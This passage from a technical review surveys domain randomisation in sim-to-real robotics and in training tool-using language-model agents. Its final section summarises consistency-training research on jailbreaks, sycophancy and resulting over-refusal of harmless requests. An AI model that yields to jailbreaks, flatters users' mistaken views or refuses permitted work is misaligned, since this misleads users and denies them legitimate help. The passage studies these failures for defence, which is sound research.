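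Jin and colleagues suggest that varied geometry strengthens the link between what the model sees and how it moves. If the table never moves, a model can learn how far to lower the arm without using the camera image. A simpler possibility is that the real table and camera were not exactly where the simulator placed them. The detailed results fit both explanations. In the plainest real setting, with a white background, familiar objects and no clutter, the model trained without variation succeeded in 14 of 120 attempts, and the one trained with varied table heights succeeded in 50. Much of the benefit therefore appeared before the researchers changed anything in the scene. If small measurement errors are the cause, careful calibration might achieve some of the same gain, as it did for the walking robots.

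They also compared drawing the settings once per episode with redrawing them for every image. Redrawing for every image raised average real-robot success over the five tasks from 20.8% to 26.7% for camera position and from 15.4% to 21.0% for background, but only from 12.9% to 13.7% for lighting. These settings can safely change during an episode because they don't affect the physics. The table height and the irrelevant objects stayed fixed within each episode, since moving them could disrupt the task.

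The paper's explanation is that constant change stops the model from relying on a fixed scene. But redrawing the background at every step also gives the model far more backgrounds to train on. With 100 demonstrations of about 85 steps each, the bell task has about 8,500 backgrounds, compared with 100 if they change once per episode. Training on more episodes, each with its own fixed background, would help separate the two effects.

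Reinforcement learning also improved transfer, even without randomisation. In a further experiment with a slightly different version of the model, training by imitation in an unvaried simulator led to success in 5.6% of real attempts. Adding reinforcement learning in the same simulator raised this to 33.4%, and randomising the simulator during that stage raised it to 42.8%. The model tries out different actions during reinforcement learning, so it also encounters situations that the demonstrations lack. For these tasks, reinforcement learning without randomisation helped nearly as much as randomising all five properties during imitation.

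### How strong the hardware evidence is

He and Xu found a lack of reported spread across robot learning, and it is just as clear in work on moving from simulation to reality. Of the 43 claims their survey grades in this area, 34 rest on a comparison that isolates what was transferred, but only 3 of those comparisons include a measure of spread. They found no independent replication of any of the 43.

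A comparison counts as isolating the thing transferred only if it keeps everything else the same, including the testing procedure and the amount of data from the target robot. For a policy that goes straight from simulation to a robot, removing one part of the training and retesting is enough. One person did the main grading and chose the strongest evidence for each claim. The grades measure how well researchers controlled the comparison, so a simulated experiment can score higher than a real-robot experiment that is more informative about deployment.

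A result counts as replicated only if a team that shares no author with the original paper has rerun the same comparison under closely similar conditions. A related success on another robot does not count. The grading covers papers up to July 2026, and a replication could exist outside the survey's collection.

Even the top grade leaves the complaint about across-seed variance largely untested, because a study can earn it by reporting the spread over repeated trials of a single policy. The standard errors for OpenAI's hand, for example, show how much one policy's results vary between attempts, but not whether a second training run would have produced an equally good policy. Xie and colleagues tested one policy per gait in their robustness trials on the real robot, and Tan and colleagues ran the best three controllers out of every hundred. Selecting the best is sensible when a robot might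 break, but it hides the bad training runs that critics of randomisation worry about.

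## Real robots: recovering the performance that caution costs

To measure how much performance randomisation costs a real robot, researchers have to train policies with several widths of randomisation and run all of them on the same machine. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, did this with two racing drones, a 3-inch and a 5-inch quadcopter, on a figure-eight track. They estimated each drone's physical parameters from flight data, then trained PPO policies with every parameter varying by 0, 10, 20 or 30% either way. They also trained one general policy on ranges that covered both drones. Each policy made three 12-second flights, and the table shows the averages:

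| Randomisation | 3-inch: simulated speed (m/s) | 3-inch: real speed (m/s) | 3-inch: real gates passed | 5-inch: simulated speed (m/s) | 5-inch: real speed (m/s) | 5-inch: real gates passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8 | 6.5 | 6 | 11.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 7.1 | 39 | 10.5 | 8.7 | 46 |
| 20% | 7.6 | 6.5 | 35 | 10.0 | 8.1 | 48 |
| 30% | 6.9 | 6.4 | 37 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 42 |
| General policy | 8.6 | 6.4 | 31 | 9.1 | 7.8 | 46 |

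The policies trained without randomisation were the fastest in simulation but soon missed gates in reality, so the performance lost to caution has to be measured against the narrowest range that works. Widening the randomisation range from 10% to 30% lowered real speed by 10% on the smaller drone and 19% on the larger one, although the number of gates passed fell by only 4% and 10% respectively. A range narrower than 10% might have been faster still.

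### Caution or poor training?

Some of the lost speed seems to come from caution. In 1,000 simulated flights with the larger drone's estimated parameters, the policy trained without randomisation crashed 2.0% of the time, and the policy trained with 30% randomisation crashed 0.1% of the time. Poor training could also make a policy slow, but there is no obvious reason it would make crashes rarer.

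A different test points towards training as a cause of slow flight. Ferede and colleagues gave some policies the true parameters as extra inputs, and gave others their recent states or actions. If a policy is slow because it cannot tell how the drone will respond, the true parameters should help. To the researchers' surprise, none of the extra inputs clearly improved the reward. Either the parameters help little on this track, or 100 million training steps were too few for the policies to learn to use them.

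On the larger drone, the general policy flew faster than the 30% policy, even though nearly all of its randomisation ranges were wider. This may be because its training kept the four motors similar to one another, while the 30% scheme varied each motor's effect separately and so produced lopsided drones. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that implausible combinations of parameters can teach a policy to ignore the wrong things. Ferede and colleagues flew only one policy per setting, so the result could also be due to differences between training runs.

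Comparing a policy with the fastest possible lap would overstate how much randomisation slows the drone. For the larger drone, Ferede and colleagues calculated a fastest lap of 1.07 seconds, while the fastest trained policy took 1.6 seconds in simulation and 1.9 in reality. But the calculated lap rises to 1.53 seconds if the drone has to pass through the centre of every gate. Most of the gap in simulation therefore comes from the policies' route, and the reward function did little to encourage flying closer to the gates' edges.

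Randomisation does not always reduce speed. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, the policy trained and tested without randomisation or noise averaged 2.6 m/s in simulation, slightly slower than the randomised policy, though each result came from a single training seed.

### Using an ideal gait as a guide

Xiao, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition*, tried to recover lost performance on a four-legged robot. They observed that policies trained for robustness earned less reward during training and carried the robot's body lower on deployment, as a precaution against disturbances. They give two causes, which they do not measure separately. Randomisation widens the range of behaviour that training has to explore. The policy also cannot observe all the physical parameters, so it learns to guard against disturbances it cannot predict.

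Their method has two stages:

1. Train an "ideal" policy in a simulator with fixed physics. Alongside it, train a model that predicts the next observation, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Turn on randomisation and train a new policy. At every step, give it the action that the ideal policy would take and the observation that the model expects to follow.

Together with the current observation, these two inputs form the "imagined transition". Under randomised physics the model's predictions can be badly wrong, so the new policy receives

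$$o^{r}_{t+1}=\big(1-\mathrm{norm}(\sigma)\big)\,\mu,$$

which shrinks the prediction when the model is uncertain. The new policy can also ignore the ideal action. When Xiao and colleagues instead added that action directly to the policy's output, training collapsed partway through.

They compared the method with HIMLoco, an existing method that already infers the robot's velocity and other hidden properties from recent observations. Both used randomisation. These are the average squared errors in following speed commands over 1,000 simulated trials:

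| Terrain | Linear speed: baseline | Linear speed: new method | Turning speed: baseline | Turning speed: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth slopes | 0.170 | 0.120 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Rough slopes | 0.387 | 0.162 | 0.164 | 0.130 |
| Stairs | 2.371 | 0.992 | 0.515 | 0.552 |
| Separate obstacles | 1.955 | 0.120 | 0.220 | 0.099 |

(The new method's errors on separate obstacles are identical to its errors on smooth slopes, which may be a copying mistake.)

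The new policy was more accurate and also harder to knock over. In 2,000 simulated pushes, many stronger than any in training, it stayed upright over 300 more times than the baseline.

The ideal policy and the prediction model both work from observations that the baseline also receives, so their outputs contain no new information about the physics. In principle, the baseline could have learned the same behaviour. The improvement must therefore come from easier training, including the additional training in the first stage, and at least part of the baseline's apparent caution was a failure to find a better policy.

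On a real Unitree A1 robot, the new policy followed a command to walk at 1 m/s more accurately than the baseline in all five conditions: flat ground, a 3 kg load, a push from behind, a disturbance to one leg, and a lawn. Each result is an average of ten trials. Xiao and colleagues did not test an unrandomised policy on the robot or report its energy use, so it is unclear how much of the performance lost to randomisation the new policy recovered.

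### Policies that infer their environment

If the policy lacks information, it may be able to get some from its own recent movements. In Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, this is the basis of rapid motor adaptation, a form of teacher–student training. The teacher uses information that only the simulator can provide, and the student learns to estimate what the teacher received:

1. In simulation, collect the true properties of the environment in a list $e_t$ of 17 numbers, including the load, the motor strengths and the friction.
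2. Use an encoder network to compress these into eight numbers, $z_t=\mu(e_t)$.
3. Train the encoder and a walking policy together with PPO. The policy receives its current state, its previous action and $z_t$.
4. Train a student network to estimate $z_t$ from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. Its loss is $\lVert\hat z_t-z_t\rVert^2$.
5. While collecting data for the student, control the simulated robot with the student's own estimates. It then also learns from the situations that its mistakes lead to.
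6. On the real robot, give the policy $\hat z_t$ in place of $z_t$.

Kumar and colleagues tested this in simulation on physics that changed during each episode and went slightly beyond the training ranges. The results average three training runs with 1,000 episodes each:

| Policy | Success (%) | Distance (m) | Share of episode before a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the true $z_t$ | 76.2 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
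| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5 | 1.34 | 0.85 |
| Plain randomisation | 62.4 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| Estimates the physical parameters themselves | 56.5 | 1.17 | 0.74 |
| Rapid motor adaptation without the student | 52.1 | 1.15 | 0.75 |

Access to the true $z_t$ improved on plain randomisation by 13.8 percentage points, and the student recovered 11.1 of them. Kumar and colleagues attribute plain randomisation's result to a very conservative policy. However, a cautious policy should fall less in exchange for covering less distance, and this one covered less distance and also fell sooner. Missing information seems to have made it worse at both.

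Estimating the physical parameters themselves worked badly. Different parameters can have the same effect on the robot's movements, so it may not be possible to tell them apart from its recent history. The eight-number summary partly avoids this problem because it only has to lead to the right action. Kumar and colleagues also tried giving the recent history directly to a single policy, but that policy walked unnaturally and performed poorly. Using a teacher turns part of the problem into supervised learning, which is usually easier.

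On a real A1, the adaptive policy often carried 12 kg, the robot's own weight, and it crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. Without the student, the robot mostly stayed upright with loads above 8 kg but did not move forward. To avoid damaging the robot, Kumar and colleagues compared their method on hardware only with the manufacturer's controller and the version without the student. That version is a weak comparison because its policy was trained with an input it no longer received, and in simulation it did worse than plain randomisation. The gain over plain randomisation on the real robot is therefore unknown.

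### When estimating the environment does not help

Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap*, made that comparison on a robot arm. They call the hidden physical parameters the context. A context estimator reads a set of recent transitions and passes a short list of numbers to the policy, which they trained with SAC. They compared three ways to train the estimator:

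- regression, which teaches it to reproduce the true parameters;
- forward prediction, which trains it with a second network to predict the next state;
- policy loss, which adjusts it in whatever direction improves the policy.

The first experiment used a simulated pendulum whose gravity, length and mass each varied from 0.1 to 2 times the usual value. Over ten training runs, the average return was −575 for a policy given no information about these values and −384 for one given the true values. Policies that used estimates from transformer-based networks averaged between −420 and −382, recovering most or all of the difference.

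When only the mass varied, there was much less to recover, with returns of −175 without context and −148 with the true mass. A bad estimate can be more harmful than none. In this case, an estimator that averaged its results over all the transitions lowered the return to −374 when trained by regression and −361 when trained on the policy loss.

In the robot task, the arm had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. One version varied the mass and friction, while the other also moved the box's centre of mass. Iannotta and colleagues trained three policies per method and gave each 60 real attempts, with four boxes on three surfaces. These are the average success rates in per cent:

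| Policy input | Mass and friction: simulated | Mass and friction: real | With centre of mass: simulated | With centre of mass: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True parameters | 97 | – | 95 | – |
| No context | 93 | 69 | 68 | 32 |
| Context, regression | 97 | 71 | 67 | 33 |
| Context, forward prediction | 99 | 78 | 78 | 48 |
| Context, policy loss | 97 | 78 | 59 | 31 |

When only mass and friction varied, giving the policy the true parameters added just four points in simulation. Not knowing these parameters therefore can't explain much of the 24-point drop on the real robot for the policy without context. Most of that drop probably came from differences that the parameters did not capture.

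Missing information did much more harm when the centre of mass was moved, lowering performance in simulation by 27 points. Forward prediction recovered ten of those points and raised success on real robots from 32% to 48%. Regression did not help. The policy-loss method produced the best policy, with 63% success on real robots, but one of its three training runs failed even in simulation.

The abstract states that policies with context did better in all settings, but these averages contradict that. The advantage of forward prediction is promising, but it is uncertain because each method had only three training runs. Iannotta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare forward prediction with a recurrent policy.

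### Narrowing the ranges with real data

Another way to reduce caution is to use data from the robot to rule out environments before training the final policy. SimOpt runs the current policy on both the real robot and the simulator, then changes the parameter distribution so that the simulated movements better match the real ones. It retrains the policy on the new distribution and repeats. BayRn trains a policy on one choice of randomisation ranges, measures the policy's return on the robot, and uses the results so far to choose the next ranges. As He and Xu note, BayRn depends on measuring reward in the real world, whereas SimOpt does not.

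Both are online methods, meaning that they return to the robot during the process. Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *DROPO*, proposed an offline method that uses only existing recordings, the setting of Fickinger and colleagues' later guarantees. The recordings can come from any safe controller or from a person guiding the arm. DROPO then works like this:

1. Draw many settings of the physical parameters from the current distribution.
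2. For each setting, put the simulator into a recorded state and repeat the recorded actions for one or more steps.
3. Calculate the mean and covariance of the resulting states, and add a small allowance $\epsilon$ for measurement noise.
4. Calculate how likely the real next state would be under a normal distribution with that mean and covariance.
5. Adjust the mean and spread of each parameter to make the recorded data more likely, and repeat.

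The choice of $\epsilon$ affects how cautious the final policy is. If $\epsilon$ is too small, the method treats sensor noise as variation in the physics, and the ranges become too wide. If it is too large, the ranges shrink to a single value.

A simulated test shows the effects of randomising too widely and too narrowly. Tiboni and colleagues made a hopping robot's torso 1 kg too light in the training simulator and did not let any method correct it. DROPO compensated by varying the other three masses, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 kg, and its policies did almost as well as one trained with the correct masses. An earlier method, BayesSim, used standard deviations of about 1.5 kg, and its policies worked but hopped more slowly. Another earlier method, DROID, barely varied the masses, and its policies transferred badly.

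On hardware, they used DROPO to train an arm to hit a hockey puck so that it stopped at a target. Five 7.5-second recordings were enough for both DROPO and DROID to clearly outperform uniform randomisation, although the uniform baseline averaged ten policies with randomly chosen ranges, and carefully tuned ranges might have done better. DROPO and DROID did not differ significantly. Both had narrowed the ranges to almost nothing, so the benefit came mainly from measuring the physics accurately, as in Rizvi and Tomar's pendulum experiment.

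### What limits online and offline methods

Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues (2023), in *Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark*, compared SimOpt, BayRn, DROID and DROPO on four simulated robots, using a second simulation in place of the real robot. Each online method could collect up to five recordings of 200 steps, about ten seconds of movement in total, and the offline methods received SimOpt's recordings. The tests covered perfect measurements, noisy measurements, and simulators in which some parameters were fixed 20% too low.

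The online methods depended on the quality of the current policy. SimOpt usually succeeded within five rounds, but a bad policy in one round could collect uninformative data and spoil the next, as happened on the simulated humanoid. BayRn did poorly with many parameters because its statistical model handles only a few well, but it was the best method on the simple hopping robot when the simulator contained errors.

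When offline methods replay recorded actions, the simulated robot can fall, which makes the rest of the recording useless for comparison. DROID had this problem on the two-legged walker. DROPO avoided it by repeatedly resetting the simulator to the recorded state, and it had the highest average return overall, but it needed measurements of the robot's full state, more computation and careful tuning of $\epsilon$.

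The benchmark shows which of these methods transfer reliably with very little data. It does not measure how much peak performance the methods recover, because Tiboni and colleagues stopped training once a policy reached a set reward.

### Making mistakes less costly with a softer gripper

Caution is useful only because mistakes are harmful, so new hardware can help by making them less harmful. In *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, Hughes (2026) used domain randomisation to train a policy to pick up objects with a rigid gripper in simulation. On the real robot, the same policy controlled either a rigid gripper or a compliant one, which gives way when it presses against something.

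When the table was 6 mm too high, the compliant gripper raised the share of attempts that achieved a lift from 36.7% to 63.3% and reduced safety stops from 53.3% to 16.7%. A small height error can press a rigid gripper hard into the table, while a compliant one can bend and continue.

This reduced the damage from errors that remained after randomisation, but it did not make the policy less cautious, because the policy never trained with the new gripper. In the speed-and-grip example, a lower crash penalty changes the best speed only if the designer retrains the policy. Retraining with a simulated compliant gripper might therefore bring a further gain, though soft contact is difficult to simulate accurately.

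### What each remedy needs

Plain randomisation needs no data from the robot, as *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* notes in its comparison of methods. Some of the remedies keep this advantage:

| Remedy | Real data before deployment | Privileged simulator information | New hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined transitions | None | Extra inputs for the critic | None |
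| Rapid motor adaptation | None | True physical parameters | None |
| Context by forward prediction | None | Which transitions share the same physics | None |
| SimOpt | Movements from each new policy | None | None |
| BayRn | Returns from each new policy | None | None |
| DROPO | Recordings of the robot's full state | None | None |
| Compliant gripper | None | None | Gripper |

(SimOpt, BayRn and DROPO also need a simulator with adjustable physics, and DROPO has to be able to set its state exactly.)

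Inferring the environment suits a robot whose surroundings or load will change, since measurements made beforehand soon become outdated. But the robot has to move before it can infer anything, and those first movements must be safe. In the hockey task, the arm gets only one hit, so an estimate based on the current attempt would come too late, and narrowing the randomisation ranges in advance is more useful.

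For precise or fast tasks, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring the important physics first and randomising only what remains uncertain. It also advises testing policies under both ordinary and unfamiliar conditions. He and Xu argue that caution helps when the target environment is unknown and failure would have serious consequences, but that it needlessly reduces performance otherwise.

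## Language-model agents: training on perturbed tools and prompts

A language-model agent acts by calling software tools. It reads a request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and parameters, then writes a call. A program runs the call and returns the result as text. The tools and their outputs are the agent's environment, so a designer can randomise them much as a robotics team randomises friction and lighting. As with robots, only some changes affect which action is correct. A typo in the request should make no difference, but after a failed call the agent may need to try again or use a different tool.

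### What makes tool-using agents fail

*AgentRobustBench* alters 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks in 22 ways, producing 3,522 altered versions. Each alteration imitates a failure reported by software developers or documented in earlier research. The paper tests 21 models, most with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, plus OpenAI's o4-mini. All of them are well behind the best models of late 2026. On unaltered tasks, the models chose the correct call 52% to 78% of the time.

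| What changes | Examples | Counterpart in robotics | Usual fall in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the agent reads | Typos, reworded requests or tool descriptions | Sensor noise | Under 5 |
| Available tools | A second tool with the same name but the wrong parameters | Clutter | 10 to 20 |
| Labels for cost and speed | A name or description that makes the wrong tool look better | – | About 40 |
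| Result of the first call | Time-out, rejected login, unreadable output | Changed physics | About 30 |

Larger models were not reliably more robust. In the LoopTool family, the 32-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter model on unaltered tasks, but misleading labels lowered its accuracy by 51 points, compared with 43 for the smaller model.

Part of the fall on misleading labels may come from the scoring. In one published example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the model calls the tool named for exactly that. The scorer marks this wrong because the expected answer is a new tool with an abbreviated name, distinguishable only by its description. Nothing in the printed request favours the new tool. Abbreviated names also caused the largest falls in this group.

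### Training on altered tasks

The team's training recipe, ToolRL-DR, starts from an existing one called ToolRL, which uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This algorithm has no critic. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ measures how widely its rewards are spread (their standard deviation). In ToolRL-DR, every attempt in a group receives the same altered prompt, so $\mu$ acts as a separate baseline for each task and alteration.

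ToolRL-DR keeps ToolRL's algorithm and reward but replaces the training examples. The full version uses 3,905 altered examples, spread evenly over the 16 alterations to text, available tools and labels. The mixed version leaves about half the examples unaltered. Neither includes failed calls, so those test transfer to an unseen kind of problem. These are the accuracies for models with 3 billion weights, in per cent:

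| Training | Unaltered | Text | Available tools | Labels | Failed first call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 60.8 | 59.4 | 41.3 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| ToolRL | 63.8 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| ToolRL-DR, mixed | 65.8 | 60.9 | 50.6 | 29.5 | 42.6 |
| ToolRL-DR, full | 64.3 | 63.4 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 41.2 |

The full version scored 12 points higher than ToolRL on misleading labels, which it had trained on, and 9 points higher on failed calls, which it had not. It scored no higher on duplicate tools, despite training on them. Accuracy on unaltered tasks did not fall. However, with 199 tasks the margin of error is about 6.5 points, so a small loss could go unnoticed.

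Compared with the first row, ordinary ToolRL training made the model worse at recovering from errors. About half of ToolRL-DR's gain on failed calls makes up for that loss.

The team also tested transfer to misleading labels by training a model only on altered text and altered tool lists. It scored 23.0%, compared with 18.8% for ToolRL, so training on the other alterations helped. Including misleading labels in a training set of the same size helped more, raising the score to 30.3%.

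### When trying again is the wrong response

ToolRL-DR's gain on failed calls comes mainly from giving up less often, so on this measure randomised training made the agent less cautious. The ToolRL model failed 808 of these tests, and in 380 of them it stopped without making another call. The full ToolRL-DR model failed 702 and stopped in about 240, but it made slightly more wrong calls, about 462 compared with 428.

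The scoring favours persistence over caution, because an agent gets full credit if its next message contains the correct call and none if it gives up, whatever the error was. This makes sense after a time-out. After an error for invalid or expired login details, however, an agent could reasonably ask the user for new ones, but it would score zero. Retrying also works less well when errors last. In a test where the time-out could recur up to three times, recovery fell from 47.7% to 14.6%.

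Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, control what the right response is. They assign each training episode to one of these situations:

- The original tool still works, so trying again can succeed.
- One tool stays blocked for the whole episode, but another can do the same job.
- Every route is blocked, so the agent should stop and hand the problem over.

Calls to unblocked tools also return a normal result only 60% of the time, until the number of failures reaches a limit. Random failures lowered success in 69 of the 70 combinations of seven models and ten sets of tasks, by up to 46.7 points.

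They then used reinforcement learning to train a model with 4 billion weights on customer-service tasks for a shop. They also wrote recovery notes, which go into the prompt and list alternative tools, rules for retrying, and how often agents recovered from each kind of error. The table gives success rates on 402 new tasks, in per cent:

| Agent | No failures | Failures, standard tools | Failures, extra tools available |
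|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| Trained with failures | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 |
| Original model with notes | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
| Trained, with notes | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 |

Training did not measurably reduce performance when the tools worked, but the notes helped far more than training did. The comparison slightly favours the notes, because they keep updating during the test using the benchmark's result for each finished task, and a deployed agent may never get that feedback. The training also transferred only weakly, adding 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a separate function-calling benchmark.

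The tests of trained agents leave out episodes where every route is blocked, because the benchmarks give no credit for stopping. It is therefore unknown whether this training teaches an agent when to give up. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) instead uses supervised training, adding examples of unsolvable tasks where the correct response is to refuse.

### How much noise training can take

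Tool failures during training can also weaken the learning signal. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan trips while each tool call failed with a fixed probability, then tested it with working tools. Failure rates up to 5% made little difference. At 10%, training was slower and less stable, and test success dropped clearly.

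The example plans used before reinforcement learning averaged about nine calls. At that length, a failure rate of 10% per call would put at least one failure in 61% of attempts, compared with 37% at a rate of 5%. The failures also affect some attempts at a task and not others, so a good plan can receive a lower reward than a bad one by chance. Bursts of large jobs caused the same problem for Mao and colleagues' job-scheduling policy.

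Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, found a way to train with heavier noise. Their method, NoisyAgent, works like this:

1. Make 64 attempts at each task, at first all under ideal conditions.
2. Add noise to some of them. The simulated user may be vague, inconsistent or long-winded, and tools may fail or return incomplete, misleading or redundant results.
3. Calculate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately for the clean and the noisy attempts, then update the model on both.
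4. When the success rate on noisy attempts is within 5 points of the rate on clean ones, make the noise harsher and more common, up to half of all attempts.

Separate baselines matter because the two groups differ in difficulty. Consider equal numbers of clean and noisy attempts, where 80% of the clean ones and 20% of the noisy ones succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. With a shared baseline, every success has an advantage of 1 and every failure −1. With separate baselines, a clean success has an advantage of 0.5 and a clean failure −2, while a noisy success has an advantage of 2 and a noisy failure −0.5. The model therefore learns most from outcomes that were unusual for their conditions.

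The averages below cover six sets of tasks, in per cent, and compare NoisyAgent with the same algorithm trained without noise:

| Model | Noisy test: trained without noise | Noisy test: NoisyAgent | Ideal test: trained without noise | Ideal test: NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | 25.9 | 28.6 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.5 | 32.1 | 35.9 | 37.7 |

Training with noise helped in both tests. The noisy test has the same two sources of noise as the training, users and tools, so it tests performance on new examples more than on new kinds of failure.

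Training with too much noise removed the benefit. On the food-delivery tasks, the smaller model scored 21.5% in the noisy test with NoisyAgent and 16.0% after training without noise. With noise in every training attempt, it scored 13.3%, and its score under ideal conditions fell from 21.3% to 14.8%. Removing the gradual increase in noise but keeping the mixture lowered the noisy-test score by only 1.5 points. Chen, Cai and colleagues did not test the separate baselines on their own.

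ToolRL-DR altered every training example without any such loss. But its tasks need only one tool call, and its alterations are fixed in the prompt, so they cannot ruin a long attempt halfway through. This may explain the difference, though nobody has directly compared the two kinds of noise.

The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a much larger model with similar user and tool noise. Results were equal or slightly better on standard benchmarks and much better under noise. This is useful evidence about the method at larger scale, but hardly an independent replication, because Meituan developed LongCat and employs several of NoisyAgent's developers.

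### Irrelevant text and unfamiliar tasks

Adding clutter to what the agent reads is a simpler form of randomisation, and it resembles image augmentation. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one text environment at a time and tested it in others. The environments were an online shop, a box-pushing puzzle, a household and a science laboratory. The researchers inserted irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, in half of the training episodes.

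Ordinary training in one environment usually made the model worse in the others. Irrelevant text reduced this damage in 11 of 15 combinations of starting model, training environment and test environment. The clearest case was a model trained in the shop. With the text, its success in the household rose from 17.0% to 25.8%, above the 21.9% it had before training. In the other 14 combinations, the model still did worse than before training. The text therefore mostly limits forgetting, and it lowered success in the training environment by at most 4 points.

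### Spread across tasks and across training runs

None of these studies reports variance across seeds. *AgentRobustBench* uses one training run for each version of the recipe, and its margins of error cover the choice of test tasks. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues report a spread over five repeats of the evaluation. Liu, Guan and colleagues trained with three seeds but publish only the means. Wu and colleagues describe "increased variance" at a 10% failure rate, but this refers to their training curves and doesn't show how much the final agents would differ between runs.

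Across-domain variance is easier to work out, because *AgentRobustBench* gives results for each group of alterations. The standard deviation of the four group accuracies is about 16 points for ToolRL and 12 for the full ToolRL-DR model, so the randomised model is more consistent across groups as well as more accurate on average.

### Consistency training

All of these methods train the model with rewards under altered conditions. Consistency training instead trains it directly to ignore an alteration, so it is the method most similar to the invariance penalties used for images. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied it to sycophancy, where a chat model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion, and to jailbreaks, where added text gets the model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse.

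Both of their methods use pairs of prompts: a clean prompt $x$ and a wrapped prompt $x'$, which adds the user's opinion or the jailbreak. The output-level method first records the original model's response $y$ to the clean prompt. It then trains the model to give that response to the wrapped one, by minimising

$$\mathcal L_{\text{output}}=-\sum_k\log p_\theta(y_k\mid x',y_{<k}),$$

where $y_k$ is the $k$th token (a word or part of a word) of the response. The activation-level method compares the network's internal activations:

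$$\mathcal L_{\text{activation}}=\mathbb E_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x')-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

Here $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ is the original weights, so the clean activations are a fixed target. The average covers only the text that both prompts share at the end, because training on every position made the model behave erratically.

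The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in per cent. The researchers trained separate models for sycophancy and jailbreaks. Where a cell has two numbers, they come from different test sets.

| Training | Resists a wrong suggestion | General knowledge | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 90.3 | 67.8 / 47.2 | 89.5 / 98.1 |
| Activation level | 86.7 | 87.8 | 52.2 / 24.0 | 81.4 / 95.2 |
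| Output level | 89.2 | 89.1 | 2.9 / 8.4 | 77.9 / 73.1 |

Gemini was already fairly resistant to wrong suggestions. In a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, activation-level training raised resistance from 62.1% to 73.3% and output-level training raised it to 74.0%, with no loss of general knowledge.

Output-level training stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, but the model also refused many more harmless requests that merely looked dangerous. This resembles the caution that critics attribute to domain randomisation, though a simpler explanation is that Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs where the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one, so every target response was a refusal. They expect that mixing in harmless requests would help, and some milder training settings did cause fewer refusals. Their margins of error reflect variation across test questions, and each result is the best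 run from a search over learning rates, so these results don't measure variance across seeds either.

The two losses also changed the network differently. On Gemma 3 4B, output-level training moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, although the responses became more alike. A model can evidently learn to ignore the wrapper without representing the two prompts similarly. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) has since applied similar penalties to attention patterns and other internal activations, with competitive results.

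*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines consistency training as training for agreement without labelled targets, so it can preserve bad behaviour as well as good. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two models with four such methods and found that hints pointing to the correct answer lost about as much influence as hints pointing to a wrong one. The hints came before the answer options in training, and the effect was usually much weaker when they came after. Slaoui and colleagues' image penalty had a similar limit with colours far outside its training range.

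*One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) applies this idea to tools by adding two consistency terms to training in the style of ToolRL-DR. The terms encourage the model to behave alike when the same task comes with differently presented tools, and the paper reports more robust agents. It compares training with and without the terms on the same altered tools, which isolates their effect. In the hardest tests, the right tool depends only on a stated cost or delay, so the model has to ignore how a tool is presented while still taking its cost or delay into account.
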